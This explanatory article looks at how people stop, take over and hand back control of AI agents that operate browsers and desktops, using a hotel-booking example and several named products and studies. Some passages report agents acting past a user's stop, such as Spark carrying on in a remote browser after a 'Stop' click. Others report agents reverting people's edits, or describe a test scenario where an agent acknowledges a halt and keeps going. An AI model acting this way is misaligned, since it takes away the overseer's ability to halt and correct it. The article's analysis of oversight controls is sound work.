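If the person stops the agent after the browser has sent the booking request, they still have to cancel the reservation with the hotel. When the agent takes one action per screenshot, the model's reasoning takes up most of each step, so the person can usually stop it before the click. When the agent runs several actions as a batch, it may click "Book" too soon after the previous action for anyone to react.

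### Abort at once, or finish something first

When a harness receives a halt, it can abort immediately, finish the current step, or finish a safe unit of work, meaning the shortest run of actions that leaves nothing half done. The table shows what happens under each option at four moments in the hotel task.

| When the halt arrives | Abort at once | Finish the step | Finish a safe unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
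| Agent is halfway through typing "12 May" | Field reads "12 M" | Field reads "12 May" | Field reads "12 May" |
| Model is still reasoning about "Book" | No booking | Agent may book the room | No booking |
| Harness has the "Book" click but hasn't sent it | No booking | Agent books the room | No booking |
| Harness has sent the click | Room may be booked, but the agent doesn't check | Agent takes one more screenshot | Agent reads the result and reports it |

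Finishing the current step is a reasonable rule when the agent is typing a date, but a bad one when it is clicking "Book", because that is the step the person is trying to prevent. Aborting immediately is safer there, provided the harness also cleans up. If it aborts while dragging the price slider, for example, it has to release the mouse button, or the person's next movement will drag the slider further.

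The case for letting the agent finish a safe unit of work before it stops is strongest when stopping partway would leave the person worse off. Suppose a person has a room booked for 21 May and asks the agent to move the booking to 12 May. The agent cancels the old reservation, and the person presses Stop before it makes the new one. Stopping immediately would leave them without a room. But to finish, the agent would have to make a booking after the person told it to stop, and they may have pressed Stop because the new price was too high.

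*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, includes a strict interruption scenario. A clear order to stop arrives just before a queued operation, while a deadline or a nearly finished task makes it tempting to carry on. The agent fails if it makes further changes, or if it acknowledges the order and continues anyway. It may still check the current state, cancel or hold pending operations, save a checkpoint and report that it has paused. It must then wait for explicit permission to resume.

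These criteria suit the hotel task well. After a halt, the agent could check whether the "Book" click went through and tell the person that the old reservation is gone, but it could not click anything else. A better plan would be to book the new room before canceling the old one. A stop between the two steps would then, at worst, leave the person with two reservations, and they could cancel one.

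### How far a stop reaches

A stop can end an action, a turn or a whole task, and the same product may offer all three. In Claude Code, pressing Escape, or Ctrl+C in the terminal, ends only the current action. The person gets the screen back, but the session keeps its lock. Anthropic says permission to use an app also lasts for the session, so Claude presumably doesn't have to ask again if the person later tells it to continue.

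Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer and scheduled tasks, can use auto browse in the person's own Chrome when a task needs a website. If the person clicks "Stop" in Chrome's Gemini side panel during such a task, only the browsing in Chrome is sure to end. Google says Gemini then tries to work out how to continue, and may open a remote browser, use a different tool or abandon the task. To cancel the task completely, the person has to click the "Stop" button in Spark's own text box.

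Someone who sees 21 May in the form and clicks the nearer button could therefore see activity in the tab stop while Spark fills in the same form on a remote computer. Spark should still ask before it makes a purchase or submits a form, so the person would probably get another chance to object, but they would be asked about a task they thought they had ended.

Closing the laptop doesn't reliably stop Spark either, because Spark may move the task to the remote browser if Chrome becomes unavailable. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* also warns that a person who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. Turning Spark off pauses its tasks, but turning it back on resumes them automatically, so a forgotten booking task could restart.

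OpenWork, which makes an agent for Mac apps, separates the commands more clearly. "Take over" pauses the agent's input, "Continue" hands control back to the agent, and "Stop" ends the current task. But stopping a task doesn't withdraw the agent's access to the computer, and a new message can start another task without another access request.

A better label would name what the button ends, such as "Stop browsing" or "Cancel booking task". These are longer than "Stop", but a person in a hurry could tell them apart.

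### Two ways a takeover can begin

If a date is wrong, a takeover is often better than a stop because it preserves the rest of the agent's work. The person can change 21 May to 12 May, then let the agent find the breakfast option.

How quickly a person can take over depends on the product. In Chrome, they open the agent's tab and click "Take over task". For Spark's remote browser, they open the task's work panel, select the remote browser, hover over it and click "Take over task" twice. According to OpenAI, people using its cloud browser ask ChatGPT for control, and it supplies a link that gives it to them. That is fine for a planned sign-in but awkward in an emergency, because the person has to type a message and wait for a reply while the agent may still be working.

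The agent can also ask the person to take over. Gemini in Chrome may ask for help with a final payment, and Spark may ask when a page needs a password or card details. In OpenAI's cloud browser, ChatGPT asks when it gets stuck.

A takeover request is useful only if the person can act on it. MacStories tested the cloud browser shortly after its launch (*Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*). On some sites the browser asked for a takeover, but the reviewer couldn't take control because the interface had frozen or the login panel never appeared. An iPhone worked better, and the reviewer was able to take over and solve a captcha after several attempts. OpenAI may have fixed these problems since, but they illustrate a failure that confirmation requests don't have, in which the agent leaves the next step to a person who can't carry it out.

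The agent also has to recognize when to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports how often the now-withdrawn ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation, a related kind of request. In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked before 91% of the actions that called for confirmation. OpenAI considers this figure an underestimate because the test had flaws. The agent asked before every financial transaction. An agent like this would be fairly trustworthy at the payment page, but less so at a step whose importance depends on the person, such as choosing a non-refundable room.

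When Bytebot, an agent that works on its own desktop, marks a task as "needs help", takeover mode switches on automatically, according to Bytebot's *Takeover Mode*. This saves the person a click if they are there, but it gives them input control even if they aren't. If someone takes control and leaves the task page without releasing it, the task stays stuck in takeover mode.

### What the agent sees during a takeover

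A person who takes over to enter a card number probably doesn't want the agent to watch. ChatGPT agent's harness took no screenshots while the person controlled the browser. Bytebot, by contrast, takes screenshots during a takeover and records every click, drag, scroll and key press in the same format as the agent's own actions. It warns people not to enter anything they don't want captured.

Bytebot records so much because it encourages people to take over to teach the agent, for example by showing it where an unfamiliar program keeps its reports. If the agent hadn't seen the clicks, it would have to find the reports by itself the next time.

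The hotel task needs both kinds of takeover. Say the person takes over at the payment page, goes back to change the date to 14 May, rejects a room facing the street, and then types a card number. If the harness captures nothing, the agent's next screenshot may show the new date, but it won't show that the person rejected a room or why the price has changed. If it captures everything, the agent's record includes the rejected room, but the card number is also saved in the task's records.

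Bytebot has a separate Desktop tab where people can log in before the task starts, and it records nothing there. This works for a login that stays active, but not for a payment that comes up in the middle of a booking.

OpenAI's cloud browser hides the username and password fields in its sign-in form from ChatGPT. OpenAI's help page doesn't specify what ChatGPT can see when a person takes over the same browser manually. Google Password Manager can help Gemini sign in without sharing the password with it, so the person may not have to take over.

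Hiding the sensitive fields and recording the rest is probably the best general approach, because it keeps the card number private and still lets the agent see the date. It depends on the harness recognizing which fields are sensitive. A person may also type something private into an ordinary box, such as a medical reason for needing a ground-floor room, so the person should also be able to switch off all recording.

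Even a completely private takeover stays private only until the person gives control back. If the card number is still visible on the payment page, the agent's next screenshot may capture it.

### Watch mode and the problem of attention

Sometimes the developer wants the person to watch what the agent is doing while the agent has input control. For this reason, watch mode in ChatGPT agent paused the agent on sensitive sites if the person became inactive or left the conversation. According to OpenAI's system card, once the agent had entered a sensitive context, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run.

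*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* says the agent took no screenshots in watch mode, but OpenAI says this only of takeovers. OpenAI's account is more plausible because the agent relied on screenshots to navigate pages.

OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* describes a similar check in the Atlas browser, where the agent pauses on sites such as banks to make sure the person is watching. For Codex on a Mac, OpenAI only advises people to stay present for payments and passwords.

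The main objection to watch mode is that a person can be present without paying attention. *On the Regulatory Potential* compares it to rules that make drivers keep their hands on the wheel of a self-driving Tesla, which a driver can follow while thinking about something else. A harness can detect that the conversation is open and that the mouse has moved recently, but these signals don't show whether the person has read a detail such as the date.

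For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, and this sometimes worked. One noticed it looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But most found the agent's record of its work hard to follow. One said they missed the end of a run "all the time" despite watching for it. Another, who said "I basically trust it," couldn't judge what the agent was doing.

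People may not notice when their attention lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that, in a study of how 12 people use AI in everyday life, users often accepted an agent's work without properly checking it and without realizing they hadn't. Advice to stay attentive may therefore have limited effect, because the people who need it may think they are already following it.

Neither study tested watch mode. Both concern agents in general, and in most of the cases Pu and colleagues describe, no money was at risk. People might watch a bank transfer more closely than a folder. Still, watch mode is best understood as guaranteeing that someone is there to press Stop, which is worth having, but not that they will notice a reason to press it.

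People may notice more when they are shown only the decisions an agent made without instructions. Pu and colleagues built a side chat called Sidecar that picks out these decisions, and tried it with 16 people who were making a web app and a video. Participants switched away from the task less, felt more involved, and noticed things they had forgotten to specify, but they also reported more mental effort. On a hotel page, a line such as "Chose the non-refundable rate" would be easier to check than a long list of clicks. It would also help the person catch a mistake, which moving the mouse every minute would not.

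### CowPilot's five-second window

CowPilot, the research agent used in the 400 web tasks described at the start, lets the person object before every action. It highlights the button or field it is about to use and explains why (Huq, Wang and colleagues, *CowPilot*, 2025). If the person does nothing for five seconds, the action goes ahead. The person can also pause the agent or reject the action, do some steps themselves, and click "Resume".

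Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic practice websites:

| Who did the tasks | Success | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| Person and GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Person and Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

When a person worked with GPT-4o, the person took only 15.2% of the steps, but the pair completed almost twice as many tasks as the agent alone. A few well-placed corrections can evidently rescue many tasks. Llama, a much weaker model, solved 4% of the tasks by itself. When a person worked with it, the person took nearly half the steps, and the pair did worse than a person alone.

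Three of the paper's own authors acted as the users. They knew the system and were presumably paying close attention, so ordinary users might catch fewer errors. The gap between 95% and 89% is fewer than two tasks out of 27, which is too small to show that a person working with the agent does better than a person working alone. GPT-4o is also an old model. A late-2026 agent would need fewer corrections on tasks like these, so the person would add less.

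When the person is also editing the page, the five-second window gives it more time to change between the agent's screenshot and its action. If that gap was 6.5 seconds, the average that Xu measured, the full delay makes it 11.5 seconds. With one relevant change every ten seconds, the chance that the page changes before the agent acts rises from 48% to 68%. The person can reject an outdated suggestion, but only if they notice that it is outdated.

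When an agent gives the user five seconds to stop an action, it treats silence as consent. Someone watching the screen has time to stop a click on "Book", but someone who has turned away to answer a question will approve it by default. The countdown works better for steps that are easy to undo. Before making a payment, the agent should wait for an answer, however long that takes.

### Predicting when a person will step in

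An agent that knew when its user was likely to object could ask at those moments and leave them alone the rest of the time. The researchers behind *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* tried to build one from the recordings of those 400 tasks, a dataset they call CowCorpus. They first sorted the 20 participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they gave control back. This produced four groups:

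- "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
- "Hands-on" users stepped in often and regularly alternated with the agent.
- "Hands-off" users hardly ever stepped in.
- "Collaborative" users made short corrections, usually earlier in the task, and consistently gave control back.

The researchers chose the number of groups and had only 20 people to divide among the four, so these may not be stable types. The differences still matter for design, because a "takeover" user who takes control of the hotel form is likely to book the room personally, and an agent that then resumes its old plan could book a second one.

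The researchers then trained models to predict at each step whether the person would intervene. The best one, a version of Google's Gemma, was right on 85.3% of 251 test steps. A rule that always predicts no intervention is equally accurate, because people intervened on only about one step in seven.

The F1 score is a fairer measure. It combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1. Gemma scored 0.302, while a rule that predicts an intervention at every step scores 0.257. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which did not have the extra training, scored 0.286 and 0.198.

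The paper also reports an improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% over the untrained models, meaning percentage points of step accuracy. The untrained models were right on only 24% and 18% of steps, far worse than the rule that never predicts anything.

The last part of the study tested the prediction model in a working agent, PlowPilot, which asks for help only when the model predicts that the person will step in. Sixteen people tried it and rated it on six questions, including their sense of control and whether it saved time. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings for CowPilot. The paper describes this as a rise in usefulness in one place and in satisfaction in another.

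This is encouraging but weak evidence that the predictions helped. Only four of the 16 had used CowPilot, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two agents. PlowPilot also interrupted people less, which they may have liked whether or not it chose the right moments. Comparing PlowPilot with a version that interrupted just as often but at random moments would have separated the two explanations. Until models predict much better, the person needs a takeover button that works at every step, including those where the model predicts no objection.

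### Should the law require these controls?

Developers decide for themselves whether to offer a pause or takeover button and what it does. Feng, Kim and colleagues propose in *On the Regulatory Potential* that regulators require such controls and five other features of agent interfaces. They point out that laws already regulate buttons. For example, marketing e-mails in several countries must let people unsubscribe with one click, and privacy rules require ways to refuse consent.

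Developers already have a commercial reason to offer these controls, because people like products they can interrupt. Feng and colleagues still want regulation, to stop companies from removing a control because it is inconvenient or because a test shows people use the product more without it. They also advise regulators to start with the features developers have the least reason to provide, and by that standard a pause button might not be the first feature to regulate.

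Defining what the button must do is harder. Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should abort immediately or finish its current step, and how it should safely undo recent actions after a takeover. The "Stop" button in Chrome's side panel would satisfy a rule that only required a visible button, even though Spark can carry on elsewhere. A more useful rule would require the agent to make no further changes anywhere after a stop, and to list what it has already done. Feng and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could check such requirements, and tests like those in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* indicate what an inspector might look for.

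It is difficult to require the company behind an agent to undo the agent's actions, because the company often doesn't control the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. For a file on a remote computer, that could be the company that runs the computer. But a hotel reservation is in the hotel's system, so OpenAI or Google could at most have the agent ask for a cancellation, and the hotel may charge for it.

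## How an agent tells the person's changes from its own

An agent can also wrongly undo the person's changes, such as the change from 12 May to 14 May in the hotel form. The person originally asked for 12 May and the agent typed it, so when the next screenshot shows 14 May, the model may treat this as a typing error and change the date back.

Attribution means working out whether the person, the agent or the software caused a change. Screenshots are poor evidence for this because they don't show how the screen came to look as it does. Two screenshots can show that a date changed, but they would look the same whether the person retyped it, the agent's keystrokes came out wrong or the page's code adjusted it. For example, a booking site may move the check-out date when someone picks a later check-in date.

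The harness can narrow down what caused a change by keeping a list of the agent's actions. If nothing on the list explains the change, the person or the software probably made it, and the harness needs other evidence to tell which.

### Designers whose edits disappeared

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of this problem with professional designers. Both studies used Figma, a design program in which a person and an agent can edit the same canvas.

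In Study 1, ten designers gave spoken requests to an agent that worked on the canvas in visible steps, with a small character marking its position. They had 15 minutes to design one section of a web page and 25 minutes to design a whole page. A half-hour interview followed.

The agent chose from 38 Figma operations, such as creating a rectangle. After each round of operations, it compared the canvas before and after to judge whether it had fulfilled its plan. If it hadn't, it started another round, up to ten in total. This comparison didn't separate the designer's edits from the agent's, so the designer's deliberate edit could look like a fault in the agent's work. The agent sometimes misinterpreted or reverted such edits.

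All ten designers said they could anticipate the agent's next steps by watching it, and most saw moments when they could help. One "wanted to just jump in and show it" what to do. But the designers whose edits the agent misinterpreted or reverted stopped intervening while it worked and kept their ideas for the interview.

Son and colleagues don't say how many designers this happened to. The lost edits were only part of the explanation, because six designers also traced their reluctance to earlier experience with other agents, which they feared would go off course if anyone changed something mid-task. The effect is still worrying for a hotel booking, because someone who has given up correcting the agent may not fix the next wrong date.

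### How CLEO separates the two

Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, with three new modules. Each module prompts a language model with instructions and some information about the canvas, so its output is a judgment that can be wrong.

CLEO's user change detection module compares the canvas at the end of CLEO's last response with the current canvas, using both an image and a list of elements with properties such as position and color. Since CLEO was inactive in between, the module attributes every difference to the designer and summarizes the changes in two or three lines.

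This works in a Figma file that only one person is editing. It would be less reliable on the hotel's page, where the site might raise the price while the agent was idle. The agent could then mistake the new price for something the person had chosen.

The attribution change module tracks changes made while CLEO is working and the designer may be working too. It uses the results Figma returns for CLEO's operations. If CLEO creates a button 200 pixels wide and the button is 240 pixels wide at the end of the round, the module infers that the designer widened it. It then writes separate summaries of what CLEO did and what the designer did.

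CLEO tells its own changes from the designer's by using the canvas that its operations should have produced in a round. It counts the difference between the canvas before the round and this expected canvas as its own work, and the difference between the expected canvas and the actual canvas afterwards as the designer's. The Study 1 agent compared only the canvases before and after a round, which mixed everyone's changes together.

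The method has at least three weaknesses:

- The list of elements gives full details only for the top level, so the module can miss a change to something nested deeper, such as the text inside a button.
- Figma can rearrange elements automatically when one of them grows, and the module might credit this to the designer.
- If the designer turns a button red and CLEO then turns it green as planned, c₁ matches r and the designer's edit leaves no trace.

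The plan update module then decides whether the designer's changes should affect what CLEO does next. It returns exactly the same plan unless the designer's action contradicts the overall goal or signals a fundamental change of direction, and it gives priority to any new spoken instruction. Minor edits and styling changes don't change the plan. The module's instructions end with "When in doubt, keep the plan unchanged."

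Keeping the plan doesn't by itself protect the designer's work, so Son and colleagues told the model that chooses CLEO's operations not to delete, revert or override anything the designer had modified, unless the designer asked. They also told the model that checks progress to leave out anything the designer had already done.

This default suits design better than booking. A design plan such as "Refine header composition for balance" can still apply after dozens of small edits. The hotel task is mostly details, and changing one digit changes what the agent should book. If the agent leaves 14 May in the form but keeps 12 May in its plan, it may later reserve a parking space for the wrong day.

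### What designers did while CLEO worked

Study 2 involved 12 designers with an average of 4.2 years of professional experience. After a half-hour warm-up, they spent 30 minutes filling an empty section of a web portfolio and 40 minutes designing a page for a startup. After a one-day gap, they watched clips of their sessions and explained what they had been doing.

Son and colleagues divided the sessions into 255 turns. A turn was CLEO's complete response to one request. The designer could do several things during a turn, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

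| Category | What the designer did | Share of turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands-off | Left CLEO alone and did something else | 69.41% |
| Observational | Watched without intervening | 70.20% |
| Directive | Gave spoken guidance or a new task | 26.67% |
| Concurrent | Edited, copied or took over part of the work while CLEO continued | 33.73% |
| Terminating | Stopped CLEO early | 7.06% |

The concurrent category includes five actions by the designer: editing the same element as CLEO, completing one of its pending subtasks, demonstrating a change by making it, copying part of its output, and duplicating its unfinished work to edit separately. Son and colleagues counted 86 turns in this category but didn't count each action separately, so the total doesn't show how often the designer and CLEO changed the same element, which is where attribution is hardest. Copying a half-finished header is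 much less likely to cause a conflict than editing it.

In 140 of the 255 turns, the designer only watched, did something else, or both. In 45 of the 86 concurrent turns, the designer edited directly and also gave CLEO guidance or a new task aloud.

The interviews suggested six triggers for stepping in:

| Trigger | Share of turns | What it led to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLEO's unfinished work gave the designer an idea | 4.31% | Concurrent work |
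| The designer wanted to see or use a result sooner | 14.51% | Concurrent work |
| The work was ready for fine detail | 9.80% | Concurrent work |
| CLEO interpreted the task in a valid but unintended way | 10.59% | Concurrent work, direction or termination |
| CLEO's work fell below an acceptable standard | 15.29% | Concurrent work, direction or termination |
| The designer thought of a new task for CLEO | 15.29% | Direction or termination |

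Only two of these triggers involve CLEO doing something wrong or unwanted, so an agent that treated every edit as a complaint would often be wrong. More capable agents should need fewer corrections, but Son and colleagues expect people to keep editing for the other reasons, such as having an idea only after seeing a draft.

The designer's response also depended on how well they knew CLEO's abilities, how important their own work was, whether showing was easier than explaining, and how they expected CLEO to react. Four designers said they left CLEO alone when they had their own work to do and correcting CLEO felt like a burden. An agent therefore can't assume that a person approves of the work they leave untouched.

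Son and colleagues never compared the two agents under the same conditions, so their studies can't show whether CLEO's tracking made designers willing to intervene again. The designers in Study 2 had longer tasks and could also stop CLEO or give it new instructions while it worked. Any of these differences could have encouraged them to step in.

Son and colleagues also report no measure of how often CLEO attributed an edit correctly. They acknowledge that the study was small and short, tested one kind of agent, and didn't vary the agent's speed or ability. The study is good evidence that designers find uses for working alongside an agent, but weak evidence that CLEO attributes edits accurately.

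### One edit, several meanings

Even when an agent can tell that the person made a change, it may not be able to tell why. Suppose the agent is booking a hotel, a train and a restaurant, and the person changes the hotel date from 12 May to 14 May. They may be correcting only the hotel date because the train was always on the 14th. They may be showing the agent that the whole trip has moved by two days and that it should change the train and the restaurant too. Or they may only want to see what a room costs on the 14th before changing the date back.

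The form looks identical in all three cases, and it would look the same if the person had accidentally changed the day by scrolling with the pointer over a date menu. Mirsky and colleagues say agents must learn to distinguish mistakes from intentional deviations. They add that feedback can concern one action, a wrong guess about the goal, a general preference or the limits of the help a person wants, and that agents shouldn't treat these alike. For example, someone who unticks "breakfast" may dislike hotel breakfasts or may just have an early train.

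Son and colleagues suggest that the agent look at which element or subtask the person changes. If a designer duplicates a card and edits the copy, the agent should probably leave the copy alone and keep working on the original. If the designer finishes a pending subtask, the agent should remove it from the remaining plan. A direct edit is harder to interpret, because the designer may want only that change or may want the agent to repeat it on similar elements. The studies didn't test these proposals.

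When a change is consequential, it is safer for the agent to ask what the person intends than to infer it. A question such as "The hotel date is now 14 May. Should I move the train too?" takes a few seconds to answer. Four designers in Study 2 also wanted to show their intentions by moving CLEO's character around the canvas. They would push it away to make it work elsewhere, or place it beside an element they wanted it to work on.

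Another approach is to keep the agent's work separate from the person's. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, built a shared editor that shows an agent's responses as comments, and tested it with 30 people in 14 teams for a week. Readers can see which text came from an agent before anyone adds it to the document. A hotel form has no place for comments, so the agent has to write in the same fields as the person.

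### What the computer records about injected input

The harness can also examine the input itself. Windows gives programs that monitor the keyboard a record of each key event. According to Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*, one bit in this record is 1 if a program injected the event and 0 if not. If the agent's harness is the only program injecting keystrokes, this bit shows whether the event came from the agent or the person.

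The agent is often not the only program injecting keystrokes. An AutoHotkey script that expands the person's abbreviations also injects them, so the harness could attribute the person's own text to the agent. The bit that marks a keystroke as injected doesn't identify the program that sent it, so the harness would have to compare each injected key with its own list of what it sent and when.

Windows can also label input messages as coming from hardware, from a program or from the system. But according to Microsoft, the hardware label includes input from programs with UIAccess, a special permission meant for accessibility tools. Input from a harness with this permission could therefore look like it came from a physical keyboard.

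On a Mac, an input event can also carry the ID of the process it came from, according to a developer listing of *CGEventField*, the set of fields attached to macOS input events. If that process is the harness, the agent probably caused the event. However, Apple's *CGEventField* page describes functions for setting such fields, so a program may be able to fake them to hide its identity.

Apple also distinguishes the state of the physical input devices from the combined state of all input sources. If Shift is down in the combined state but not in the physical state, a program is holding it. A harness could use this to avoid mistaking its own Shift press for the person's.

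These markers don't help when the agent changes the date through the accessibility interface, because there is no keystroke or click to mark. A harness that attributes every change without injected input to the person would misattribute the agent's change.

### What the website can tell

Websites have their own marker, isTrusted, which is true for events that the browser generates, including those that follow a user's action, and false for events that a script dispatches (JetBrains, *isTrusted*). Buchanan's *Intent to Implement and Ship* (2015) proposed adding it to Chromium, mainly so that browser extensions could tell a user's actions from those of a script on the page.

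The browser normally marks an agent's click as trusted if it comes through the operating system or Chrome's debugging interface, because it processes that click much like one from a mouse. A value of "true" therefore doesn't prove that a person clicked "Book", though the marker can help detect some agents that work through page scripts.

A separate property, navigator.webdriver, can show a site that the browser is under automated control. Shekyan (2017), in *Intent to Implement & Ship*, proposed a version for Chromium that was true if the browser had started with certain automation settings. The property applies to the whole browser, so in a shared session it would have the same value for the person's clicks and the agent's. It is also reliable only if the browser sets it correctly.

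WebMCP, a proposed web standard (Google, 2026), comes closer to marking individual actions. A hotel could label its booking form as a tool for agents, and the browser would fill in the fields when an agent called that tool. According to *Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), the person must then click the submit button unless the site allows automatic submission. On submission, the site receives a value called agentInvoked, which is true if an agent triggered the form.

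The name "agentInvoked" is misleading. Parker (2026), in *Early Feedback from the Angular Team*, found that the value was true even when the agent had only filled in the form and the person had submitted it. Parker suggested "agentPopulated" or "agentParticipated" instead. Beaufort replied that the value shows whether an agent filled in the form, and liked both suggestions.

So if the agent fills in 12 May and the person changes it to 14 May and clicks "Book", the hotel could still receive "true". The hotel would need separate values for who filled in each field and who clicked the button. These could still be added, since freshman.tech's *WebMCP* (2026) described the standard in September as an experimental draft that Chrome was still testing.

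### Whose name is on the booking

People outside the session may also need to know who acted. A hotel may refuse a refund because its records show that the customer chose a non-refundable room, or an employer may want to know whether an employee or an agent placed an order.

Ordinary website accounts don't record whether the person or the agent took an action. OpenAI warns Codex users that sites may treat approved clicks, form submissions and signed-in actions as coming from the user's account. The hotel would then list the person as having made the booking, whether or not they had noticed the date. The warning doesn't settle who is legally responsible.

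The agent's own records should be more informative, but they can omit important actions. OpenAI gave businesses logs of conversations with ChatGPT agent, which has since been withdrawn, but the logs didn't include individual actions on the agent's virtual computer. An employer could read the request for a hotel room but couldn't see who changed the date. The user's conversation history kept screenshots until the user deleted them, but these didn't show what the user did during a takeover.

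In December 2025, OpenAI expanded its business logs, adding log files that customers can't alter and new logs for administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex usage. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* lists audit, authentication and app logs among the current categories. These categories don't guarantee a record of each click, since a usage log could show only that Codex ran for ten minutes.

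Codex also has a review pane, but changes made through desktop apps may not appear there until someone saves them to disk and the project tracks them. By then the person may have edited the same document, and the saved file would contain both sets of changes.

In Microsoft's Windows agent workspace, each agent has its own account. Microsoft (2025) announced that administrators could use standard event-log tools to observe what agents do under those accounts. Microsoft has also set a goal for Windows to be able to verify agents' logs with an audit log that reveals tampering. Because the agent has a separate account, a person who shuts down the computer during its task may see a warning that "someone else" is still using the computer.

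Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes a newer form of isolated session in which Windows attributes everything the agent does to the agent's identity. The initial release supports only non-interactive sessions. For agents on cloud computers, Microsoft says Windows 365 for Agents records prompts, tool use and outcomes in an audit trail that runs from the user's request to the agent's action. Of these systems, this is the closest to a log that someone could use to explain a mistaken booking.

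Separate accounts work best when the person and the agent also work separately. If the agent uses the person's signed-in browser, it acts through the person's account on the hotel's site, so its changes would appear as the person's in a log that recorded only the account. If the person took control inside the agent's session, their clicks would appear in such a log as the agent's. To show who changed the date from 12 May to 14 May, the log would also need to record when input control passed between them, the value before and after each edit, and who approved the final click.

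## How control goes back to the agent

A takeover usually ends with a handback, in which the person returns control so the agent can continue the task. A safe handback takes six steps, though it may appear on the screen as a single click. Suppose the agent has filled in the hotel form for 12 May, then the person takes over and changes the date to 14 May. The table shows what can go wrong when a step is missing.

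| Step | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- |
| The person signals that they have finished | The agent starts while they are still editing, or never starts |
| The harness restores the agent's input and view | The agent's clicks don't reach the page, or it clicks without seeing the page |
| The agent takes a new screenshot | It clicks where "Book" was before the takeover |
| The agent works out what changed | It treats 14 May as a typing error and changes it back |
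| The agent revises its plan | It leaves 14 May in the form but buys a train ticket for the 12th |
| The agent confirms its next step | It acts on a wrong guess about what the person wanted |

The harness should first discard any click left over from before the takeover, then restore the agent's input. The agent should take its screenshot after the person's last keystroke, or it may see a half-typed date.

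The agent's working memory can also be out of date. In the harness that Zhou and colleagues built for people's own computers, the agent can ask the user to log in and then carry on, because the harness preserves the agent's program variables, its links to windows and tabs, and the task history. But if a program stored "12 May" in a variable before the takeover, the variable will presumably still hold that date afterwards, even if the user has changed the date on the page, so the agent has to read it from the page again.

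Resuming can also fail. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, tried to continue from its earlier state when the person returned control, but sometimes it had to restart the run or ask the person again. OpenAI didn't publish how often this happened. Restarting does little harm after a login but is riskier after a purchase, because an agent that starts the hotel task over will try to book a room again.

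### Handing back with a button

With a button such as Chrome's "Resume" or "Give back task", the agent waits until the person clicks, so it can't mistake a pause for the end of the person's turn. But it also keeps waiting if the person forgets to click.

The signal can also get lost. In the bug report *Agent does not auto-resume when replying to an Agent View question*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes answering an agent's question from a different view of the program. The answer appeared in the conversation, but the agent stayed idle until the user sent another message, such as "continue". This is harder to notice than a forgotten click because the person can see their reply on the screen and would reasonably assume the agent received it. This is one report about a coding tool, but the same thing could happen wherever an agent accepts replies in more than one place. A visible change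 when the agent resumes, such as a new line in the chat, would at least let the person notice when it hasn't.

### Handing back through a script or a link

Some companies rent remote browsers to developers, whose scripts can call in a person when they get stuck. In Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop*, the script sends the person a link to the live browser with an instruction such as "Please log in". The person opens the link, tries to do the task and selects "Done" or "Failed", and the script continues with that result.

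Selecting "Done" is a clear signal, but someone who logs in from a phone may close the page without selecting it. The script then waits until its time limit, which can be up to 30 minutes, or indefinitely if the developer didn't set one. The link can also expire before the script stops waiting. In Cloudflare's sample code, the link expires after five minutes but the script waits for ten, so a person who first opens the link after seven minutes presumably can't use it.

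AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* advises developers to plan for timeouts and rejected requests, and suggests that a login may need more time than a captcha. The person may still have acted before the timeout. If they clicked "Book" ten seconds before it expired, a script that responds by running the task again could make a second reservation.

Browser Use has a simpler version. The agent searches for flights, the person picks one in the live browser, and someone presses Enter in the script. The agent then gets a new task and sees the browser as the person left it. Here the new task is only to read the selected flight's details, so little can go wrong even if someone presses Enter too early. If the task were "book the selected flight", the agent could repeat a booking the person had already made.

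BrowserAct's *Remote Assist* keeps the login and page position when the person finishes, so the agent can continue with its next command. The description doesn't mention a check for other changes. A check isn't needed after a captcha, but without one, a command chosen before the takeover may be wrong.

### Resuming automatically

A script can also watch the page and resume without a signal from the person. Cloudflare's example checks a hidden label on GitHub that is empty when nobody is logged in and contains the username after a login. Once the label fills in, the script moves on to another page. ChatGPT's cloud browser also resumes once the user has signed in, according to MacStories.

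This works well for logins because success is easy to detect and nobody has to remember a button. But the person may not have finished when the login succeeds. For example, they may have signed in to the hotel's site with a work account and want to switch to a personal one. If the agent resumes at once, they have no time for the account check that OpenAI recommends. The script may also never detect the login if the site changes the label, while the person reasonably assumes that signing in gave control back to the agent.

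A harness could also resume the agent after the person has given no input for a set time. Like the typing timer that holds back an agent's actions, this can mistake a pause for the end of the person's input, and pauses during a takeover can be much longer, for example when someone goes to fetch a bank card. If one pause in 20 lasts longer than the timer and the person pauses ten times, the chance that the agent starts too early at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

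A pause in typing or clicking is a poor sign that the person has finished with a booking form. Once the agent detects a login, it can start reading the page again, but it should wait for the person to hand back control with a button or a reply before it changes anything they might still be editing.

### When the person has already booked the room

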